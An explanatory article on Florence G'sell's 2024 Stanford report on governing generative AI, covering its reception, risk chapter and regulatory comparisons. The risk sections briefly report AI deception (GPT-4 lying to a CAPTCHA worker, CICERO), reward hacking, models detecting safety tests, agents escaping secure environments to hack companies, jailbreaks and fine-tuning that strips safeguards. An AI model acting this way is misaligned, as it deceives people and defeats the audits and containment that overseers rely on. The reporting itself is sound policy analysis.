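# Florence G'sell's "Regulating under Uncertainty: Governance Options for Generative AI" (2024)

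## What is the report, who made it, and how was it received?

*Regulating under Uncertainty: Governance Options for Generative AI* is a 460-page report by the French law professor Florence G'sell on how governments and companies could govern generative AI. Stanford University's Cyber Policy Center, which studies technology, governance and public policy, published it in 2024, less than two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT and governments around the world began drafting rules for the technology.

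Most of the report surveys laws, bills, voluntary codes and treaties. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's web page for the current edition, *Regulating Under Uncertainty* (2024), the aim is to put all the options "on the table" in one place so that policymakers can learn from each other. G'sell also argues that governments should regulate before they know how the technology will turn out.

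### The author and the making of the report

G'sell came to AI from private law, which governs relations between individuals and companies. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's notice for her March 2024 seminar, *Regulating Under Uncertainty*, she first worked on tort law (compensation for wrongful harm), judicial systems and comparative law. She later moved to online platforms, blockchain and digital sovereignty (a state's control over the technology it depends on). When the report came out, she was a professor at the University of Lorraine, held the Digital, Governance and Sovereignty Chair at Sciences Po in Paris, and led Stanford's Program on Governance of Emerging Technologies as a visiting professor. She still leads the Stanford programme in 2026, but her Sciences Po chair ended in 2025. Her current university profile, the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Florence G'sell*, lists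 her as on leave from Lorraine and affiliated with the École Normale Supérieure in Paris and Singapore Management University.

G'sell's report grew out of a practicum, a course in which students research a policy problem for an outside client. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who co-directs the Cyber Policy Center, taught it in spring 2023. Under the plan in Stanford Law School's *Governance and Regulation of Emerging Technologies (809A)*, three student teams studied blockchain, virtual reality and generative AI, one technology each, looking first at harms, then at private governance, then at government regulation. G'sell's report follows the same order. She thanks some thirty students by name and describes their work as her starting point. One of them, Chris Suhler, stayed on to help with the material on the United States.

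The client for the course was the McCourt Institute, since renamed the Project Liberty Institute. It is part of Project Liberty, a nonprofit that the entrepreneur Frank McCourt founded to promote responsible technology. In June 2023, Project Liberty announced that Stanford had joined the institute as a founding partner alongside Georgetown University and Sciences Po (Project Liberty 2023). The institute then funded G'sell's programme at Stanford. It therefore had ties to two of the three universities where she held posts, Stanford and Sciences Po. It also had public views on the power of technology companies. The report's acknowledgements thank the institute for its support and do not mention any role in the drafting.

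In the acknowledgements, G'sell credits the people who helped her cover the report's many legal systems. Suhler and Ashok Ayyar worked on American federal and state rules, Jiaying Jiang, Jasmine Shao and Sabina Nong on China, Arpit Gupta on India, Tally Smitas on Brazil, and Ryoko Matsumoto on Japan. Zeke Gillman covered international initiatives and several other countries, including Canada, the United Kingdom, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. Keeheon Lee advised on South Korea, and Elliot Stewart tracked what the AI companies were doing. G'sell credits nobody for the European Union, and she probably wrote that part herself, since she had already published on EU digital law.

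Two versions of the report are in circulation. The July 2024 draft assesses regulation as of June and carries a notice that its page numbers are not final. Stanford updated the revised second edition to September 2024.

Both versions have seven chapters. After an introduction, G'sell explains the technology and its supply chain, then the risks, then what companies do on their own initiative. The fifth chapter covers national and regional regulation, the sixth covers international bodies such as the United Nations and the OECD, and the seventh draws conclusions. In the draft, the fifth chapter fills about 265 pages, more than half the report. About a hundred of those pages are on the European Union, compared with fewer than 70 on the United States and fewer than 40 on China. In the July draft of *Regulating under Uncertainty*, G'sell (2024) defends the space she gives to the AI Act, the EU's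 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, by arguing that it presents many of the basic choices any regulator must face.

### The main terms

Generative AI models learn patterns from large datasets and then produce new text, images, sound, video or code. Many are also what the AI Act calls general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, which can serve many different tasks, unlike a spam filter. The developer of an open model publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine the model's behaviour. Anyone can then run and modify the model, and the developer cannot take it back. Meta's Llama was the leading example when G'sell wrote.

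She arranges the forms of regulation by how much the state does:

- Under self-regulation, companies set and follow their own rules, with no binding force from the state. Where they make voluntary commitments at a government's request, as American firms did for the White House in 2023, G'sell speaks of "encouraged self-regulation".
- Under co-regulation, industry and public authorities write or supervise the rules together.
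- Under command-and-control regulation, the state sets binding rules and punishes breaches.

According to *New Report Unpacks Governance Strategies and Risk Analysis for Generative AI*, a Stanford Cyber Policy Center news item on the report, the United States encourages self-regulation, China uses command and control, and the EU has a binding law with elements of co-regulation.

### The case for acting on incomplete information

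G'sell starts from a dilemma that legislators face. If they move aggressively against every hypothetical risk, they may inhibit a technology with large benefits, but if they are too cautious about regulating at the outset, they may miss the chance to steer the industry away from foreseeable harms.

G'sell argues that AI is harder to regulate than other new technologies because private companies hold most of the expertise, which leaves legislators "legislating in the dark". She cites Stanford's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics on the field, which reports that universities led in releasing machine-learning models until 2014, but that in 2023 industry produced 51 notable models and academia 15. A government that wants to know what an advanced model can do, or what a safety rule would cost, must largely ask the companies, which have an interest in the answer.

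G'sell argues that governments have to act on the information they have, because perfect information may arrive too late to keep generative AI off a path towards "existential or unacceptable risks". She writes that regulation is "both urgently needed and unpredictable", and acknowledges that bad regulation may be counterproductive.

G'sell considers it "particularly important" to regulate the technology itself, meaning the models and their developers. A law on particular applications, such as AI in hiring or medicine, works only if the regulator can predict those applications, which is very difficult with a general-purpose model. She does not reject rules for specific uses, which let the law adapt sector by sector, and she points out that the AI Act contains both kinds. She also concedes that a law on the technology needs precise technical definitions, and she finds the AI Act's definition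 of a general-purpose model rather broad and vague.

G'sell's argument shows that delaying regulation does harm, but not whether it does more harm than a bad rule. The introduction estimates neither, and such estimates would be hard to produce given the uncertainty the report starts from. If society can recover from nearly all of the worst outcomes, waiting and correcting mistakes looks much more reasonable than G'sell allows.

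### Howell's opposite conclusion

Bronwyn Howell, who teaches at Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand, started from the same uncertainty as G'sell but reached different conclusions. Her report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, came out on 31 October 2024, three days after the launch event for G'sell's report. Howell was not replying to G'sell, but the two reports are useful to compare.

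Howell (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, bases her argument on the distinction between risk and uncertainty. Risk management assumes that people can identify what might go wrong and how likely it is. That works tolerably well for older software, which engineers built for precision. Generative models adapt continuously and produce endless variety, and people use them in social systems that nobody fully understands either. The possible harms are therefore unknown in advance, and procedures for managing known risks cannot prevent them. Howell accepts that some harm is inevitable while society learns. She wants rules specific to particular uses, and ways to deal with the consequences of harm without discouraging development. She thinks insurance is the more promising model for this. HealthExec's *4 points crucial to the nimble regulation of GenAI*, a trade-press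 summary, quotes her proposal that regulators consider an insurance fund, possibly international, to compensate people for unexpected harms. She compares the present with the early days of the car.

Some scholarly work supports G'sell's view of what rules should target. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) identifies four differences between generative systems and the predictive systems that policymakers designed their existing tools for. G'sell would agree that generative AI breaks old regulatory assumptions. Yet the paper's first recommendation is to target use cases and impact.

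Each position is partly at odds with its own premise. Howell's use-specific rules require a regulator to foresee how AI will be used, and G'sell favours regulating models because that is difficult. Compensation avoids this problem, since nobody has to predict a harm to pay for it afterwards. But it only works for harms that money can repair and that leave an insurer solvent, so a fund would do little about the catastrophic cases that make regulation urgent for G'sell. Howell's strongest point is that safety testers can only look for dangers somebody has thought of, and G'sell's argument for early action does not remove that limit.

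G'sell has since begun to study insurance, which has its own uncertainty problem. In a June 2026 interview, Renaissance Numérique's *Regulating AI in a fragmented world*, she reported that some insurers consider hallucinations, the false statements that models produce, entirely uninsurable because the data do not allow reliable predictions of a model's behaviour, while others are willing to try. She nevertheless expects liability and insurance to settle much of what Europe and the United States cannot agree on by statute. Insurers can force a company to get an independent audit by refusing to cover its model without one, even if the law does not require it. She thinks this pressure would fall mainly on smaller firms that build on the largest developers' models, because those developers may be rich enough to do without conventional cover. Her position is close to Howell's remedy but has a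 different purpose. Howell wants insurance to pay for harms that nobody could prevent, while G'sell still argues in the interview for independent audits before release.

### Reception

The Cyber Policy Center launched the report with a panel at Stanford on 28 October 2024. The fullest account is The Stanford Daily's *Leaders in policy and tech call for balanced AI regulation* (2024). G'sell opened with the dilemma of whether to wait for scientific consensus before regulating, and described a 14-year-old in Florida who killed himself after becoming obsessed with a Character.AI chatbot. She acknowledged that some details remained unclear, but took the case as a reason for proactive regulation. She also said that rules are often out of date by the time legislators finish them. Her own report was already out of date on one point, because the second edition described California's AI safety bill,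 SB 1047, as pending, and Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed it on 29 September.

State Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's sponsor, sat on the panel and defended the bill as an attempt to reduce risks without hindering innovation. He warned that AI could repeat the history of social media, where weak regulation had let harms to young people's mental health build up. He said Congress had done little of significance on technology in more than 25 years, apart from forcing the Chinese company ByteDance to divest from TikTok. Gerard de Graaf, the EU's senior digital envoy to the United States, argued that regulation can help business because predictable rules build consumer trust. He added that a company in Europe can work to one standard across 27 member states, whereas American firms face a patchwork of state laws. Janel Thamkul, deputy general counsel at Anthropic, agreed that the risks were urgent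 and called for transparency and public feedback, but warned against overly cautious measures that block beneficial uses.

The panelists all wanted some regulation and differed only in emphasis. The Stanford Daily doesn't report any of them taking a position like Howell's, so G'sell's main argument faced little challenge at the event.

The report received little press coverage. Apart from Stanford's own announcements and its student newspaper, web searches turn up only one article, Krishnamurthy's *Governments must act on AI risks despite uncertainty, warns report*, in the Indian magazine Down To Earth. Krishnamurthy opens with the danger of delay, then accurately summarises the three national models, the weakness of voluntary industry commitments and the new international agreements, but does not assess the report's argument.

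Substantive criticism is even scarcer, and searches found only one example, a short newsletter post. harrisonpllc objects in *How do we regulate AI when the future is a moving target?* that flexible rules need regulators with technical skill and the political will to revise them quickly, and that real governments are slow and exposed to lobbying. harrisonpllc also says the report favors tools such as sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it. These do not appear among the five observations in G'sell's executive summary, which concern the target of regulation, transparency, enforcement, the balance of public and private power, and open models. The worry about capacity is still fair, and G'sell partly shares it. She writes that enforcement may matter more than legislation, and that the AI experts governments would have to hire are expensive and scarce.

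The Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, includes the report in an online collection of research. Searches of the web and preprint servers found no academic review of the report and no paper that cites it. These searches can easily miss legal scholarship, much of which is in subscription databases, so some citations may well exist. Still, two years after publication, there is no sign of a scholarly debate about the report, and other specialists have largely not tested its central argument.

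## Which risks does it describe, and how seriously does it take each?

G'sell devotes the third chapter of the July 2024 draft, about 70 pages, to the risks of generative AI. She summarises the main debates, focusing mainly on the risks that matter for policy. She does not try to settle the scientific questions, and refers readers instead to the May 2024 *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which governments agreed to commission at the UK's AI Safety Summit. In her June 2026 interview with Renaissance Numérique, she called this chapter the hardest to write.

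G'sell groups the risks by whether they come from the technology's present limits, how people build and use it, privacy and copyright law, or its long-term effects on the economy, the environment and society. This grouping is easy to follow, but it splits up the discussion of one of the most serious risks, losing control of AI. Models that pursue the wrong goal appear under technical risks, agents that deceive or seek power under social risks, and artificial general intelligence under long-term effects, some 60 pages after the first. Readers have to combine all three discussions to judge the danger.

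### Technical and social harms

The first technical risk is jailbreaking, in which users word their requests to get around a model's safeguards. G'sell still sees no solution to it. In the interview she said that developers of image generators feel overwhelmed by users who want child sexual abuse images and keep finding ways past the blocked prompts. The second is misalignment, in which a system pursues a goal its designers did not intend. OpenAI once rewarded an agent for hitting targets along a boat race course, and the agent went in circles, crashing and catching fire, because that earned the most points. Models also invent facts, as a lawyer discovered after citing six non-existent cases from ChatGPT in a court filing.

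Opacity makes all these faults harder to correct. Developers cannot explain in detail why a model gives a particular answer, and they withhold much of what they know. OpenAI published nothing about GPT-4's size, training data or training method. G'sell saw some improvement. Stanford researchers scored leading developers on 100 indicators of transparency, and the average rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024.

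The group of ethical and social risks is the longest, and it mixes documented harms with speculative ones. Fraudsters used a cloned voice to impersonate a company executive and steal $35 million. NewsGuard, which monitors disinformation, found that ten leading chatbots repeated Russian disinformation narratives 32% of the time. Women make up 39% of American doctors but appeared in only 7% of the images of doctors that researchers generated with Stable Diffusion.

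G'sell reports mixed evidence on emotional dependence. In a survey of 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, 3% said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. However, Linnea Laestadius and colleagues found users who were distressed by the chatbot's emotional demands, and some who contemplated self-harm when the company moved features to a paid version. Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide have since made this risk much more prominent. It is also close to G'sell's greatest fear now. She told Renaissance Numérique that she worries about millions of people confiding in machines owned by a few barely accountable companies, which might one day tell them how to vote.

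### Privacy and copyright

Generative AI threatens privacy because developers collect personal data without consent and because models memorise it. Milad Nasr and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" and got long passages of its training data, including names, email addresses and phone numbers.

G'sell lists many copyright lawsuits but no judgment on whether a company may train a generative model on protected works without permission. Artists had sued Stability AI and Midjourney, book authors had sued OpenAI and Meta, and the New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Several developers argued that training is fair use, the American exception that allows some unlicensed copying. OpenAI was also buying licences, including one from News Corp reportedly worth as much as $250 million over five years. G'sell overreads a ruling that let programmers proceed with a suit over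 GitHub's coding assistant. She took it to vindicate their theory, but the judge had only allowed the case to continue, not decided who was right.

Courts have since begun to answer the question. In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled that training on books was fair use, for different reasons:

- In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup found the training highly transformative. He did not excuse the pirated books that Anthropic had downloaded to build a permanent library, and the company later agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement.
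- In *Kadrey v. Meta*, one of the suits on G'sell's list, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He added that unlicensed training would be illegal in many circumstances.

In November 2025 a Munich court held OpenAI liable for song lyrics that its models had memorised. G'sell's concern about memorisation has therefore held up better than her remark that Europe had no lawsuits as prominent as the American ones. She says little in this chapter about how companies obtained their training data, the issue that proved expensive for Anthropic.

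### The economy and the environment

G'sell expects a few companies to dominate because few can afford to train the most advanced models. The computing power for training cost an estimated $78 million for GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

G'sell is less sure about jobs. The OECD put the occupations at highest risk of automation at about 27% of employment, but she reports that experts often expect jobs to change more than disappear. When Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied an AI assistant in a call centre, less-skilled workers became about 35% more productive and the most skilled hardly improved. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center is much blunter in its summary of the second edition, where it predicts "massive job displacement" with a confidence that the studies in the draft do not justify.

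G'sell's energy figures are the weakest in the chapter. She multiplies Google's 2009 estimate for a web search by ten to get 3 watt-hours per chatbot query. The multiplier comes from Alphabet's chairman, who had said that an exchange with a chatbot could cost ten times as much as a search, but he was talking about money rather than electricity. The result is close to the 3.96 watt-hours that researchers measured for BLOOM, an open model, so it may have been roughly right at the time. G'sell acknowledges that there is no accepted method for measuring AI's environmental impact and that most leading developers do not report their emissions.

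### Ranking the risks, and the case of biological weapons

G'sell gives no scores or probabilities. She comes closest to ranking the risks at the end of the chapter, where she sorts them by certainty. She distinguishes risks that people generally acknowledge but cannot measure well, such as disinformation and environmental damage, from risks whose existence experts still dispute, such as loss of control. In the same summary, she calls military applications and bioweapons the "most alarming" uses, which are among the least certain.

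The chapter is less alarming than this summary. G'sell concedes that military AI does not always involve generative models, and she warns against exaggerating the biological risk. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's news item quoted the alarming line without these qualifications, so its warning is stronger than hers.

G'sell's main evidence on biological risk was an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Students without a science background questioned chatbots for an hour and got the names of four potential pandemic pathogens, along with advice on how someone might obtain them. This shows that chatbots gave relevant information, but not that the students could have made a pathogen. G'sell therefore agreed with the international report of May 2024, which found no strong evidence of a clear current threat and no clear evidence that the models helped more than the internet did.

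The successor to that report, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), supports a somewhat more worried version of the same view. It was published in February, and over 100 experts contributed to it, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). It found that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse, according to a summary by Fattahi (2026), also titled *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But it remains very uncertain how much AI adds to the real-world danger, because biological weapons are still difficult to make in practice, as Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards* explains.

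G'sell has since gone further. In the interview she called recent bioweapon tests "somewhat concerning" and said that AI now gives people without advanced skills access to work that once required highly specialised researchers. She didn't name the tests, and the February findings don't establish as much as she claimed.

### Cyberattacks, agents and emergent capabilities

AI agents can plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser. G'sell judged that their risks "remain largely theoretical", though she knew that agents could already do some damage. Richard Fang and colleagues had shown that agents running on GPT-4 could hack websites without knowing the vulnerabilities in advance, which the open models of the time could not do. She weighed this against the benefits for defenders, such as Google's use of Gemini to repair 15% of the bugs it had found.

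Part of G'sell's caution comes from a dispute over emergent capabilities. Jason Wei and colleagues use this term for abilities that large models have and smaller ones lack, so nobody can predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the apparent jumps may come from how researchers measure ability. If a test gives credit only for a completely correct answer, steady improvement can look like a sudden leap. G'sell leaves the matter open and adds that wider use of large models might reveal abilities nobody has yet detected. The dispute is mainly about whether researchers can predict an ability, and it has little bearing on whether a model that deceives people is dangerous.

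Two of G'sell's examples of dangerous abilities are real instances of deception. In a pre-release experiment, GPT-4 pretended to be visually impaired to persuade an online worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block bots. CICERO, a system Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, planned false alliances with human players, although Meta had meant it to be honest. ChaosGPT is much weaker evidence of AI with its own aims, because its users had instructed it to destroy humanity, and it did little more than research nuclear weapons and post tweets.

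G'sell's discussion of self-replication relied on a study by Megan Kinniment and colleagues, who tested four AI agents on 12 tasks relevant to earning money, acquiring computing power and copying themselves. The agents were far from capable of self-replication, but the researchers did not rule it out for agents in the near future.

By early 2026, AI agents had reached the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions, as Fattahi notes. But they still could not reliably carry out long attacks without human help, because they lost track of what they were doing and failed to recover from simple errors, according to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*.

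Then in July OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. OpenAI's agents had communicated and collaborated covertly before the attack. *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court* (Linford, 2026) reports that the state sued OpenAI on 16 November over 80 loss-of-control incidents, including the Hugging Face breach. The figure of 80 is the state's allegation, but the breach alone makes the description "largely theoretical" out of date.

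Another February finding that Fattahi lists is that some models have learned to distinguish safety tests from ordinary use. This could undermine the independent audits that G'sell wants before release, because a model that recognises an audit may behave better during it than afterwards.

### Open models

G'sell compares what happens when an open model and a closed model turn out to have a defect. The developer of a closed model can repair it once for everyone, though the change may disrupt products built on the model. Copies of an open model run separately, so a defect that appears in one copy after download does not spread to the rest. But if the model already had the defect when people downloaded it, each of them has to fix their own copy.

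The second situation is deliberate misuse. Here the closed developer has a clearer advantage because it can monitor users and cut them off. Meta released Llama 2 with a guide to responsible use, but other developers promptly published "Llama 2 Uncensored", a version without the safety features.

Closed models have weaknesses too. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's own customisation service, using ten examples at a cost of less than $0.20. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues concluded that existing research was not enough to establish the marginal risk of open models, the danger they add to what people can already do with other technology.

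G'sell does not say whether open models are more dangerous. That was reasonable given the evidence in 2024, but she could have given more weight to the fact that OpenAI could change its service after Qi's experiment, while Meta could not recall Llama 2. She is similarly cautious about the most powerful models, which lawmakers identify mainly by the computing power used to train them. She notes that nobody has confirmed that these models are the most dangerous.

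### Existential risk

The existential worry is that AI more intelligent than humans could destroy most or all human life. This worry usually involves artificial general intelligence, which G'sell describes as a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. She begins with warnings, including the one-sentence statement of May 2023 in which Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and many scientists ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

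G'sell next turns to the sceptics, under the heading "Relativizing existential risk". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed the threat as "preposterously ridiculous". The linguist Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, objected that focusing on it distracts from harms already happening.

Most of this evidence is opinion from open letters, essays and interviews, and G'sell acknowledges that there was little research on the likelihood of losing control. In her conclusion she leans towards the sceptics, arguing that a model's broad abilities do not show that it is self-aware or has a goal opposed to human interests. But the case for existential risk requires neither self-awareness nor hostility. Earlier in the chapter, G'sell quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's argument that a system with many different goals has reason to seek control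 of its environment, because control helps it achieve them, but she does not return to this argument in her conclusion.

Her view seems to have changed little. In the interview she said that talk of AI destroying humanity goes "pretty far into the realm of futurism". She distinguished that scenario from catastrophic risks, such as AI that controls military systems or energy supplies falling into the wrong hands. She mentioned the bioweapon tests when discussing these catastrophic risks.

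In 2024 G'sell pointed out the paradox that AI companies publicise the dangers of their technology while withholding the information others need to assess them. Anthropic has since gone beyond publicity by postponing training of its next model until January 2027 and asking Congress to consider an initial wait of 60 to 90 days before significantly more capable models help improve future ones, according to Linford (2026), in *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge*. Delaying a product costs a company more than signing an open letter, though Anthropic's actions do not prove that the danger is real.

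## How does it compare the European Union, China, the United States and other countries?

G'sell compares governments mainly by how much regulation they leave to AI companies. Her scale runs from the hands-off United States to command-and-control China, with the European Union's co-regulation in between. This order appears in the executive summary of the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's July 2024 draft and on the Center's page for the second edition.

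The scale is a useful summary, but G'sell doesn't apply it consistently. In her conclusions, she treats the United Kingdom as the clearest hands-off case and moves the United States up to "encouraged self-regulation". She also classifies one American programme in two ways. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency without regulatory powers, drew on a working group of more than 2,500 members to write voluntary guidance on generative AI. G'sell cites this as co-regulation in her introduction, but in her chapter on national rules she counts NIST's voluntary standards as encouraged self-regulation.

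The scale mixes up who writes the rules with whether companies have to obey them. G'sell classifies both Singapore and the EU as co-regulation. Both consult companies, but companies may ignore Singapore's guidance, whereas the EU can fine them up to €35 million. She defines command and control as binding rules with penalties, which would put much of the AI Act closer to China on the scale, and she concedes that parts of the Act fit that model.

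### The European Union

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before generative AI was widely known, as a law about uses. It sorts AI systems into four levels by the risk of their intended use:

- The Act bans uses with unacceptable risk, such as social scoring and predicting that a particular person will commit a crime.
- It allows high-risk uses in areas such as hiring, education, health care and border control, but providers must manage the risks, keep records, check their data and make human oversight possible.
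- Limited risk covers most chatbots and image generators. People must learn that they are dealing with AI, and providers must label what the system produces.
- The Act adds no duties for minimal-risk systems such as spam filters and video games.

After ChatGPT came out, EU legislators added separate duties for general-purpose models, regardless of their use. A developer must document how it trained and tested the model, and give the firms that build on it enough information to use it properly. It must also adopt a policy for obeying EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. G'sell finds some of these requirements vague. For example, developers must state the model's energy consumption, but it is unclear whether that means the energy used to train the model or to run it. By contrast, she found nothing about the environment in the Chinese rules, and nothing about AI's own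 environmental impact in the American ones.

The most capable models count as posing "systemic risk". Their developers must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has taken more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the threshold that American officials chose. (The draft explains the unit as calculations per second. That is a slip, because these thresholds count the total over the whole training run.)

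Developers of open models are partly exempt. They do not have to write the technical documentation or supply information to firms that build on the model, since anyone can inspect it, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data. G'sell calls the conditions for the exemption stringent. The developer must publish the weights and architecture, let anyone modify and redistribute the model, and charge nothing, even indirectly through paid support. Developers of open models with systemic risk get no exemption. They have the same duties as developers of closed models, although they cannot recall a model once it is released.

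The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, the part that best fits G'sell's label of co-regulation. Companies, independent experts, civil society groups and public authorities work on the code together, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the law. G'sell points out that the Act gives academic researchers no specific role. The EU's Digital Services Act, by contrast, lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms.

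The Commission published the code in July 2025, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. G'sell had written that adherence would be "essential" for establishing compliance, which was too strong, since Meta may show compliance in other ways. But Meta is still bound by the Act, which makes the code more than a voluntary promise like those made in the United States.

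The rest of the Act has taken effect in stages. In JSS's *AI Act* (2026), an interview in a French legal newspaper, the lawyer Alexandra Jouclard says that the bans applied from February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models from August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot and disclose deepfakes. The start date for technical marking of AI-generated content was 2 December.

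The main duties for high-risk systems were also due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). As a result, the EU's rules for models apply before its main rules for uses, although it wrote the rules for uses first.

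G'sell criticises the postponement as backtracking. In her interview with Renaissance Numérique, she says Europe adopts ambitious rules and then retreats for fear of Donald Trump, which sends a contradictory signal. Jouclard is more forgiving, arguing that the authorities need the time as much as the companies do. In August, France still needed a law to divide supervision among four agencies. G'sell has reason to take this argument seriously, since she warned in 2024 that the number of bodies involved could slow the Act down.

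### China

China has regulated AI one technology at a time. Its 2021 rules cover algorithms that recommend and rank content online. Its 2022 rules cover "deep synthesis" (artificially generated or altered media), and its 2023 interim measures cover generative AI services. In February 2024, a national standards committee added detailed safety requirements for training data and output.

G'sell sees control of information as the main aim of China's rules on generative AI. Providers must verify who their users are, monitor what they type and screen training data for "illegal or unhealthy information". When a model produces forbidden content, the provider must stop it from spreading, report it to the authorities and correct the model, if necessary by further training. The provider is also legally responsible for the content as its producer. G'sell found that the United States and Europe had not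 yet settled who is legally responsible for a chatbot's output.

China requires services that can influence public opinion or mobilise the public to register. The registry dates from the recommendation rules, under which providers file the type of algorithm and a self-assessment with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator. This partly solves the problem G'sell describes as legislating in the dark, because the regulator learns something about each system without waiting for companies to volunteer it. But the requirement depends on political influence, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not have to register on that ground alone.

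In the draft, G'sell says China leaves little room for self-regulation or co-regulation, but some of her evidence suggests a looser system. Under the 2023 measures, officials are to balance control with innovation, and in the same year a Beijing court gave a man copyright in an image he had generated with more than 150 prompts. The US Copyright Office generally considers prompting alone too small a contribution to earn copyright.

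G'sell has since moved towards this view of China's regulation as less strict. She told Renaissance Numérique that, apart from the mandatory surveillance rules, the Chinese model is "quite flexible", with non-binding guidelines and extensive dialogue between companies and the regulator. She describes Europe in similar terms. China still belongs at the far end of her scale for censorship, but perhaps not for the rest of its AI policy.

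She also credits China with taking addiction seriously. Its rules require providers to keep minors from becoming dependent on generative AI. She says in the interview that the Americans completely reject such measures, but that is too sweeping, since California adopted a law in October 2025 that requires companion chatbots to remind minors to take breaks.

China has continued to add targeted rules instead of passing one general AI law. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata. In December 2025, the regulator proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human companions, including measures against emotional dependence.

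### The United States

When G'sell wrote, the United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI. The Biden administration began by asking leading companies for voluntary commitments. In July and September 2023, they promised to test their models with outside help, share information about dangers and develop watermarks for AI-generated content. The government had no way to verify compliance, so it relied, according to G'sell, on the companies' goodwill and concern for their reputations.

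Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, mostly told federal agencies to write reports and guidelines, but it also required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to report on their safety and cybersecurity measures. In the 2024 draft, G'sell calls the order the most significant American action on AI to date. She also calls it ambitious, which fits the number of subjects it covered. In the interview she calls it "already minimalist", which fits how little it required of companies.

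The states went further. A 2024 Colorado law requires developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care against discrimination when a system helps make important decisions about people, such as whom to hire. California's SB 1047 would have regulated the models themselves, covering those that exceeded the federal computing threshold and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down completely. The bill mainly targeted "hazardous capabilities", such as helping to create a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks that cause $500 million in damage.

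The Stanford Cyber Policy Center draft is rather harsh on California's SB 1047. It calls key terms vague, warns that open developers would be held responsible for other people's misuse, and suggests that the bill could stunt beneficial uses by regulating "the technology as a whole". Yet G'sell concludes that regulating the technology itself is particularly important. These positions would be compatible if the draft objected only to the bill's wording, but it also objects to the bill's focus on the technology. The contributors who worked on the American material may have been more sceptical than G'sell, but she never explains why a duty to test powerful models is sensible in the EU and excessive in California.

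Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 for reasons similar to the draft's. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings. A year later he signed SB 53, which also targets the largest developers but is less demanding. They must publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Colorado postponed the effective date of its law from February to June 2026.

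At the federal level, Trump revoked Order 14110 on his first day back in office in January 2025. His allies in Congress then tried to use a budget bill to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that pursues the same goal by other means, including lawsuits against states. G'sell thinks the order raises serious constitutional problems, because a president cannot in principle take away the states' power to legislate. In 2024 she had foreseen the underlying dispute, in which companies generally want a federal law that replaces state laws, while civil society groups want one that sets a minimum and lets the states go further. An earlier federal privacy bill had failed over the same disagreement.

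G'sell's remark in the interview that Trump does not want to hear about AI regulation seems to date from around the turn of the year, since she describes his order as just issued. She was speaking before June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, as Lawfare reports in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The United States still has far fewer written rules than the EU, but its government no longer takes a hands-off approach to the most capable models.

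### Other countries and the Council of Europe treaty

For the remaining countries, G'sell drops the scale and sorts governments by whether they were passing a law, reconsidering their earlier refusal to pass one, or still refusing. She expected the number of binding laws to grow. It has, but more slowly than she thought, and the new laws are mild:

- Brazil had a bill with graded risk levels, much like the AI Act, and G'sell expected its adoption "very soon". The Senate approved it in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies had still not voted on it a year later.
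- Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act was part of a larger bill on privacy, Bill C-27. It lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.
- Japan was considering binding rules for high-risk systems. The law it passed in May 2025 mainly promotes AI and contains no penalties.
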